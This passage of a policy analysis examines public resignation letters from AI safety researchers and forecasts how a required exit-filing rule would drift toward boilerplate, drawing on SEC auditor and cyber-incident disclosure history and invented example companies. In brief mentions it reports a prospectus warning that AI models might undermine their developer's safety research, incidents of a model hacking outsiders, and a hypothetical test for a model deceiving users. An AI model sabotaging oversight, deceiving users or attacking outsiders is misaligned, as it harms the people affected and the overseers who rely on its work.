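| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Pressure on values, and a wish to write | Two documents he could not share | A colleague, Ethan Perez, praised his work as "critical" to safety |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | A reckless race | What his colleagues believe about the danger | Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy |
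| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | A culture of fixing problems afterwards | Two incidents that were already public | OpenAI pointed to outside evaluators, better monitoring, and pauses in training |

None of these replies includes a different account of why the person left. Altman partly agreed with Leike. In the two latest cases, the company left the person out and described its safety program in words that could answer any critic. This is legally safer, since a company can't defame a former employee over motives it never discusses, but it gives readers little help in judging whether Robinson was right about the culture.

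The replies did include testable claims about the companies. OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training after the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out when it would slow development or strengthen its safeguards, is a weaker defense than it sounds. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control.

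Companies are more willing to give a reason when they dismiss someone. Not long before Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what Mint calls policy violations involving sensitive information. That wording could describe selling secrets to a competitor or showing a worrying test result to someone outside the company. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch's account of Robinson's exit reported no link between the resignation and the dismissals.

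### Whether protest letters are becoming standard

Robinson began his essay by admitting that his announcement had become "something of a cliché" and that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". He is right about the content, since Leike, Coxon and Robinson all say in some form that competition or the rush to release products leaves too little room for safety. Each could have copied the charge from another and changed the company's name, which is close to this report's definition of boilerplate.

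The letters became alike in a different way from corporate boilerplate. Lawyers copy a risk factor because copying is easy and safe, while publishing a protest requires some sacrifice from the author. The writers do not seem to be sharing a template, and only one of them quoted Rilke. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that some critics call the resignations part of a coordinated campaign, which the people concerned deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, and said that the decision to speak was entirely his. A hired publicist might make future letters more uniform, but a simpler explanation for the similarity so far is that people who worked under similar pressure at two competing companies may be describing the same thing.

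The letters probably remain good evidence that the writer objected to something, since few people who leave for better pay would write one. But readers can learn little from them about what the objection was, and less as the general charge becomes familiar. A reader who has seen "they are racing" in four letters can't tell from the same charge in a fifth whether its writer saw a test canceled or is repeating a criticism from widely read essays.

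### People who leave without a letter, and people who stay

These five people are not typical leavers. They disagreed strongly enough to fight in public, and most could expect another job or didn't need one soon. VKTR's *A World in Peril* mentions others who left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur said they were going to "start something new", and the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI. They may have had no other reasons for leaving. Moving to a competitor is hard to reconcile with fear of the whole industry, though it would fit a dispute with one employer.

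Some reasons for leaving are hard to classify. In *Saying Goodbye*, mellogood, a member of Anthropic's web and brand teams, wrote in June 2026 that the cause was burnout in an industry that never stops speeding up. Any company would file that under personal reasons. According to Playtech, Robinson made a similar complaint, saying that he and his colleagues were too busy with current projects to change anything fundamental. Overwork on a safety team can be a safety problem, and neither "personal" nor "disagreement" describes it well.

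Selection probably biases the evidence in two ways. Public letters make leavers look more willing to speak than they are, so a right of reply copied from the auditor rules would draw fewer and blander letters than Robinson's. They also make leavers look vaguer than they are in private. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025, reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use, according to The American Bazaar. That claim is specific enough for an investigator to test by comparing the drafts researchers submitted with the papers OpenAI released.

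The clearest statement in Coxon's case came from someone who hadn't resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post gave no probability. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees are more concerned. Their support was partial. Coxon had said that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade, a much shorter period than Hubinger's, and City AM notes that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

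Directors who dissent while still on a board seem to face milder consequences than those who resign in protest, and the same may be true of AI safety staff. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Exit filings would record only the signers who left. A regulator would learn more about how worried safety staff are from a confidential yearly survey of current employees.

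### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are normal in share offerings. The law encourages them, because the 1995 safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, and investors who lose money can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

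In its S-1, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the models that write its code and do its safety research might undermine that work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The two judgments are compatible, because Nolan compares the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

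Mowshowitz's comparison is the most relevant to exit filings because it covers statements from the same company in different forms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". An investor who had followed the Coxon affair seven weeks earlier would know which people that meant and roughly what odds they gave, but someone who read only that phrase would learn just that somebody there was worried.

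In the week of Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor saying there was "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". Anthropic later used similar wording, saying that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Such wording is popular because a company can truthfully use it about any risk.

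Anthropic included a concrete case, but one it had already published in 2025. It described how, in September of that year, it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Robinson's essay similarly cited incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. Repeating a published fact carries little risk because the fact has already done whatever damage it was going to do to the company, and no confidentiality agreement covers it.

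Boston 25 News lists the possibility that Anthropic won't keep key staff among the filing's "mundane" risks, beside regulatory obstacles. This is one of the oldest standard warnings in annual reports, and it could appear in the prospectus of a company where nobody had resigned in protest. If Anthropic listed on a stock exchange, it would have to report certain events on Form 8-K, but neither Sharma's departure nor Coxon's would have required a report.

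### Frameworks written for California

The frameworks that SB 53 requires offer a closer parallel, since there too a developer describes its safety work in its own words. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review with twelve co-authors, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The review says the choices California is making now, a year after the law passed, include how detailed the frameworks should be. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, and the rules under review apply to both companies.

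Anthropic's use of that freedom is suggestive. It already had a voluntary scaling policy, but for SB 53 it wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin calls weaker and says contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic could answer that a compliance document only has to contain what the law requires, and that a company that included all its voluntary promises would be punished for having made them. That answer is reasonable, but it also shows the problem, because a careful company promises less in a document when false statements about it can bring a penalty. By the same logic, a developer that now posts a warm and fairly informative farewell to a colleague would write a less informative one once a regulator was reading.

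A specific explanation, like a specific promise, may have to be withdrawn. Calvin also says that Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and that the company later walked this back. Amodei replied to Calvin's list with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53. But anyone at Anthropic who drafts the next explanation will remember that the last one named a cause and had to be withdrawn, whereas a statement like "We are reviewing the incident" never has to be.

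### Where the comparison with auditors fails

The best available evidence on stated reasons for leaving is about auditors, but AI safety departures differ from auditor departures in ways that mostly make them harder to study and regulate.

The SEC defines what counts as a disagreement with an auditor, but no such definition exists for safety researchers, who also issue no reports of their own. Robinson came closest because he drafted safety reports, but they were OpenAI's, and he could not have refused to sign one as an auditor can. Leike had a disagreement with his employer by any sensible definition. Coxon objected to the whole enterprise, and Sharma may have had a disagreement that only two confidential documents could confirm. A regulator would have to write a new definition, with help from the developers.

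Researchers studying auditors can use restatements to show which departures were warnings. Serious incidents at AI developers are harder to use this way because there are only a few companies and, lately, many incidents. Studies of directors count what goes wrong in the twelve months after one leaves. By that measure, every departure from OpenAI in the year before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would count as a warning, including those of people who left for family reasons and of Cunningham, whose complaint was about publishing economic research. If an incident follows 95% of disputed departures and 95% of the others, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Researchers would need an outcome tied to the leaver's own work, such as whether a later incident involved a test that person had wanted to run.

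The small number of cases is also a problem. A study would need about 480 disclosed auditor disagreements to detect a modest effect on restatements. If AI developers lost ten people a year to publicly known disputes, collecting that many cases would take 48 years, and the companies and their models would change greatly in that time.

Naming an auditor in a filing embarrasses no particular person, because an auditor is a firm. An exit filing would name an employee, and removing the name would do little to protect them. If a developer reports that someone on its five-member biological-weapons team left in March after objecting to a release, her next employer can work out who she is. Yearly totals would protect her better, but readers couldn't learn anything from them about a particular release.

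Auditors also can't own shares in the companies they audit. AI researchers often hold a lot of their employer's stock, and someone with a thousandth of 1% of a company worth $1 trillion has $10 million at stake. That gives her a reason to be discreet. It also means she may give up money by leaving early, so her decision to do so is evidence about her motives. Coxon told Axios that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, a competitor, which could give him a motive to criticize Anthropic, but he criticized OpenAI as well. A baseline exit filing would include none of this, and outsiders know when his shares would have vested only because he told a reporter.

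## How a required exit statement would probably change over time

Nobody has seen an exit filing yet, but US companies already have to report another kind of event they would rather not explain. Since 18 December 2023, a listed company that judges a cyberattack to be material has had four business days to report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. It must describe the material aspects of the attack's nature, scope and timing, and any actual or likely material impact. The company writes the text itself, in a hurry, knowing that its customers may sue over the attack. A developer would write the baseline exit filing under similar pressure and with less instruction about what to include.

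### What companies have written about cyberattacks

The earliest companies to file did so quickly but disclosed little. Morrison (2024), in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, reported a count by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton that covered roughly the first hundred days. Eleven companies had filed, eight of them within four business days of detecting the attack. That is sooner than the rule requires, because the deadline runs from when the company decides that the attack is material. Nine of the 11 did not identify any material impact, even though the item is meant for material attacks. According to the law firm Hunton, every early filer also added a disclaimer about forward-looking statements, which the form doesn't require.

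By February 2025, 26 companies had filed. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that about 17 disclosed a disruption to their operations and 20 disclosed that attackers had reached or taken data. Only six identified the attacker by name or type. Seven named a material impact in the first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. Companies were most willing to disclose what outsiders would probably learn anyway, since customers notice an outage and often have to be told about stolen data. Outsiders wouldn't normally learn of a researcher's objection to a release.

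Item 1.05 requires a company to file missing details once it has them, and nine companies described the stolen data only in an amendment. The baseline has no such duty, so a developer would file only one account. Lawyers can also learn from amendments to leave details out. One company blamed a foreign state for its attack and later had to correct this to a criminal group, which it could have avoided by not naming an attacker.

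Two reviews from February 2025 disagree about whether the filings were improving. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) describes companies as quick to report but unwilling to give more than minimal detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings, especially those under Item 1.05, contained more information about the affected systems and data than earlier ones. Both could be right, because the SEC had changed which companies used Item 1.05.

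### How the filings moved to another item

On 21 May 2024 the director of the SEC division that reviews company filings asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for attacks that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. He suggested using another item, such as the voluntary Item 8.01 (Gerding, 2024, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). Investors might otherwise mistake minor attacks for serious ones, he wrote in a passage quoted by the law firm Jenner & Block.

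Companies followed the suggestion. Debevoise counted 17 companies using Item 1.05 before the statement and nine between the statement and the end of 2024. Over the same periods, the number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. The later Item 1.05 filings were more informative. Two of the first 17 companies named a material impact in their initial filing, compared with five of the next nine. A gap that large in that direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

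Letters to individual companies had a weaker effect on the text. SEC staff wrote to the clothing company V.F. in January 2024 and asked it to describe all the material impacts of its attack. V.F. amended its filing but disclosed no further impact. That summer the staff sent 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings, including one to AT&T. The company had reported the theft of call and text records covering nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances. The staff asked for more detail and for the reason AT&T had used Item 1.05.

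The move to Item 8.01 has lasted. Debevoise's May 2026 tracker, as reported by ComplianceHub (2026), lists 29 companies under Item 1.05, 50 under Item 8.01 and five under both. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort nearly 293,000 Form 8-Ks by event rather than item number. The model tagged 309 filings as cyber incidents, 48 of them under Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, companies have filed about two-thirds of the tagged incidents under other items. The tags are imperfect, and many of those attacks were surely minor, in which case the companies did what the SEC asked.

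Some companies may also have wanted to avoid the label. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, tracked share prices from the day before to five trading days after 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies. Shares fell by an average of 3.1%, and by 7.5% for companies worth less than $2 billion. Block didn't subtract movements in the wider market or compare these filings with those under Item 8.01, so the attacks themselves may explain the whole fall. Even so, these figures might influence an executive choosing between the two items.

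Some Item 8.01 filings are specific. According to a data vendor's page, *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, the retailer Five Below used the item in July 2026 to report that an intruder had tricked an employee, got into one computer and copied some files, none containing personal data. Five Below also gave the dates of the intrusion and its discovery. It had little to lose by giving these details, just as a developer has little to lose by announcing that a researcher is becoming a professor.

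The SEC has punished a specific false statement. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar reported under Item 8.01 that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. The SEC alleged that Flagstar had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' Social Security numbers, and in December 2024 the bank settled for $3.5 million without admitting the findings. By February 2025, the SEC had brought no case over an uninformative Item 1.05 filing.

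Item 1.05 appears to have survived 2026, though in April five financial trade groups urged the SEC to repeal it, along with Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to describe their cyber risk management in annual reports. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the groups' joint letter, argues that ordinary disclosure rules already cover material attacks. The SEC has been cutting other disclosure duties, and on 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed simpler disclosure of executive pay, which would not change Item 1.05. Anyone who wants exit filings to stay informative for ten years has to allow for the possibility that regulators will think companies disclose too much.

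### Four stages

If a legislature adopted the baseline exit filing, its text would probably pass through four stages. The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others, and the stages could overlap.

At first, each developer would write in its own voice. The fictional Corvane might file the first of these statements, and a smaller invented rival called Halden the second:

> Dr. Chen resigned on 9 April. She thought we should finish testing whether our new model deceives users before we released it, and we disagreed.

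> Raj is off to teach high-school physics in Duluth, as he has threatened to do since 2021. We'll miss him.

This opening stage is mostly inference. The best support for it is the burst of rewriting that followed the SEC's 2005 risk-factor rule, before the text stabilized. The cyber filings count against it, because nine of the first 11 companies left out the fact readers most wanted. Those companies had experienced securities lawyers, as the largest AI developers do. The largest developers might therefore skip this stage, and only smaller ones like Halden might be candid.

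Corvane's wording would change as soon as candor cost it something. Suppose that a customer harmed by the new model sues and quotes the sentence about Dr. Chen in the complaint. The next time someone leaves after an argument, Corvane's lawyers write the filing:

> Dr. Lindqvist has decided to leave Corvane for a combination of personal and professional reasons. We thank him for his contributions to our safety mission.

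The evidence for this safe formula is the strongest of the four. Judges have tended to accept vague warnings, Flagstar paid a penalty over a precise sentence, and large US companies almost never attribute a director's resignation to a disagreement. Most of that evidence concerns forecasts, cyberattacks and board departures, but a resignation over safety gives a lawyer at least as much reason for caution. Any estimate of how soon companies would adopt the formula is a guess, but it would probably take less than two years.

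Other developers would then copy it. Halden's lawyers, who had been letting the founder write the farewells, would find that no regulator had objected to Corvane's sentence and use it themselves:

> Raquel Osei has decided to leave Halden for a combination of personal and professional reasons. We thank her for her contributions to our safety mission.

There is also good evidence of copying. Lawyers draft share offerings from other companies' recent documents, and companies changing auditors mostly repeat the SEC's phrases. SIFMA describes "notable convergence" in the cyber sections that Item 106 requires, which it attributes partly to companies mirroring their peers. The trade groups were arguing for repeal and had a reason to make the texts sound useless, but their members write some of them. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) reviews older research.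 One study it cites found that the link between what companies wrote about cyber risk and their later incidents weakened after the SEC asked for better disclosure in 2011. Another found that companies wrote more after an attack but found no evidence that they wrote better. Some researchers still found that the length of the text reflected real risk, but length wouldn't help readers assess a two-sentence exit statement.

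In the last stage, a developer would relabel departures so that it owed no statement. The baseline covers safety staff who resign or are dismissed, and both halves of that definition leave room. A fixed-term contract can simply expire, and a researcher can stop being safety staff before she goes. Corvane might post this notice to its employees:

> From 1 May, Dr. Haddad will move from Model Evaluations to Product Quality as a senior adviser.

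Dr. Haddad leaves on 30 June, and Corvane files nothing. Under the cyber rule, companies began using a neighboring category within months, but the SEC had invited them to. The closest case of a company doing this against the regulator's wishes is Hewlett-Packard, which classed a director's protest as a quarrel with the chairman to avoid explaining it. The claim that AI developers would move people between teams to avoid filing is an inference. Even if they did, it would be hard to prove, because researchers often change teams for good reasons.

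### Forty exits, ten of them over safety

Suppose Corvane loses 40 safety staff a year, and that disputes over safety helped cause ten of those departures. Before reading a filing, a reader who knows these rates should put the chance of a dispute at 25%. In the candid first year, six of the ten filings on disputes say so. One of the other 30 wrongly cites safety, perhaps because a researcher who wanted more money gave a nobler reason. Then

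$$P(\text{dispute} \mid \text{safety cited}) = \frac{6}{6+1} \approx 86\%$$

$$P(\text{dispute} \mid \text{safety not cited}) = \frac{4}{4+29} \approx 12\%$$

Both kinds of filing are useful, because a reader can be fairly confident if she sees a citation and can halve her estimate if she doesn't.

After the wording has drifted, only one of the ten filings on disputes cites safety, and none of the other 30 does. The one that does is still a reliable sign of a dispute. For the rest,

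$$P(\text{dispute} \mid \text{safety not cited}) = \frac{9}{9+30} \approx 23\%$$

That is almost the 25% she started with, so she learns next to nothing from 39 of the 40 filings. Measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, the first year's filings remove about a third of her uncertainty about all 40 departures, and the later ones remove about 6%.

Candid filings would also become riskier for companies as they became rarer. In the first year, Corvane's filing is one of seven that cite safety, and a reporter might not bother to call. Once it is the only one, it becomes a story. Corvane's lawyers would then have a stronger argument for dropping the citation, and the last informative filing might disappear without any change in the rule.

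Relabelling would make the record look better while making it less complete. If Corvane moves four of the ten unhappy researchers to other teams before they leave, it files 36 statements, six of them for departures over disputes. One cites safety, and five of the other 35 (14%) hide a dispute. Each remaining filing looks more reassuring than before, but only because the four departures that outsiders most wanted to hear about are missing.

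### Four versions of the rule

The table applies four versions of the rule to the same 40 departures. The middle columns use invented rates, so they are only illustrations. The last column is a rough judgment of how likely each version is to have met its predicted fate five years after the rule takes effect.

| Version | Disputes a reader could spot, of 10 | Chance of a dispute behind any other filing | Predicted fate | Confidence |
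|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 23% | Nearly every filing uses one of two or three shared sentences | High, about 85% |
| Baseline with a reply letter | 3 | 19% | The developer's text is the same, and a few letters a year contain nearly all the news | Moderate, about 70% |
| Fixed fields with counts and dates | 2 | 22% | Counts and dates stay useful, while the answers about objections weaken | Moderate, about 60% |
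| Fixed fields with a regulator's review | 6 | 13% | Answers stay informative while the regulator keeps interviewing leavers | Low, about 50% |

The table's figures for the reply letter are based on the assumption that two leavers a year contradict the developer, which leaves seven disputes among 37 unremarkable filings. Auditors' letters are nearly always routine, and directors who resign in protest seem to get fewer board seats afterward, so most researchers with something to say would probably keep quiet. Those who did write would still make the rule worth having. The main doubt is whether the developers' staff, who have been unusually outspoken, would write more often than directors do.

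Under the assumptions in the row for fixed fields, managers have learned to hear objections by phone, so the form reports written objections in only 20% of disputes and 8% of other departures. On this measure the form does slightly worse than the letter, and a reader also has to sort the two real disputes from two or three false alarms. But the table leaves out the form's main strength, which is recording how many people left, what jobs they held and when they left. Dolphin and colleagues found that, under the SEC's Item 5.02, share prices moved more than twice their normal daily amount after 17% of filings about a chief executive's departure, compared with 10% for routine officer appointments. Job titles are hard to make vague, and investors evidently cared which job was changing hands.

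A regulator's review could keep that question working at its original rates of 60% and 10%. The evidence that regulators can hold disclosure to a standard is mixed. After the SEC's 2024 statement, companies got better at using Item 1.05 for the right attacks, but V.F.'s amendment revealed no new impact. Politics is the bigger risk, since two SEC commissioners voted against the cyber rules in 2023 and the trade groups want Item 1.05 removed. An exit rule that depended on a vigorous regulator could become an ordinary form after one election, which is why the most promising version gets the lowest confidence.

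### Signs of drift

An outside observer, such as a university group that collected every filing, could look for several signs that the statements were losing their value:

- After the observer removes names, job titles and dates, different developers' statements share most of their three-word sequences. Risk factors from two different companies normally share about 1%.
- Fewer filings name a model, a test or a decision in the reason they give, while the filings stay the same length.
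- One developer changes its stock sentence, and others make the same change within a few months.
- Former employees publish accounts that contradict the filings more often, or a lawsuit reveals emails that do.
- More safety staff move to other teams in the six months before they leave.
- The headcount doesn't add up. If Corvane starts the year with 200 safety staff, hires 50 and files 40 exits, it should end with 210. If it reports 195, then 15 people left the safety staff without a filing.

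The last two signs require data that the baseline wouldn't produce, though a form with headcounts would reveal most of it.

People would most often quote a falling number of filings that cite safety as a sign of drift toward boilerplate, but the number could also fall because there were fewer disputes. If Corvane started listening to its researchers, disputes might drop from ten a year to two, and fewer filings would cite safety even if all of them were candid. To tell which had happened, an observer would need confidential interviews with a sample of the people who left.

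### Results that would refute the forecast

Those interviews would also provide the clearest test of the forecast. Suppose that, five years into a baseline rule, researchers confirmed 20 departures over safety and then read the filings. If the forecast is right that only about one in ten would admit the dispute, they should find about two that do. The chance of finding eight or more would then be less than one in a thousand, so that result would mean the baseline forecast was wrong.

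This prediction would also be wrong if developers competed on candor. If specific filings helped one developer recruit, others might copy its specificity as readily as they would copy safe wording. The first sign would be the share of specific filings rising for several years without any letter or penalty from a regulator. This doesn't seem to have happened with disclosures of risk factors or auditor changes, but those companies weren't competing to hire from a few hundred people who care how an employer treats dissent.

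Some results would undermine only part of the forecast. If the first year's filings were already uniform, the forecast would be wrong about early candor, but its prediction for the fifth year would stand. If transfers out of safety teams stayed at their old level, developers would not be relabelling departures as transfers, and the filings would at least cover everyone who left. If more than half of the people in confirmed disputes wrote reply letters, the table would be far too pessimistic about the second version, and a right of reply might do more good than the form. If "yes" answers to the question about objections became rare after confirmed disputes, even while a regulator was interviewing leavers, review wouldn't be enough to keep the form informative, and its questions would need replacing every few years.
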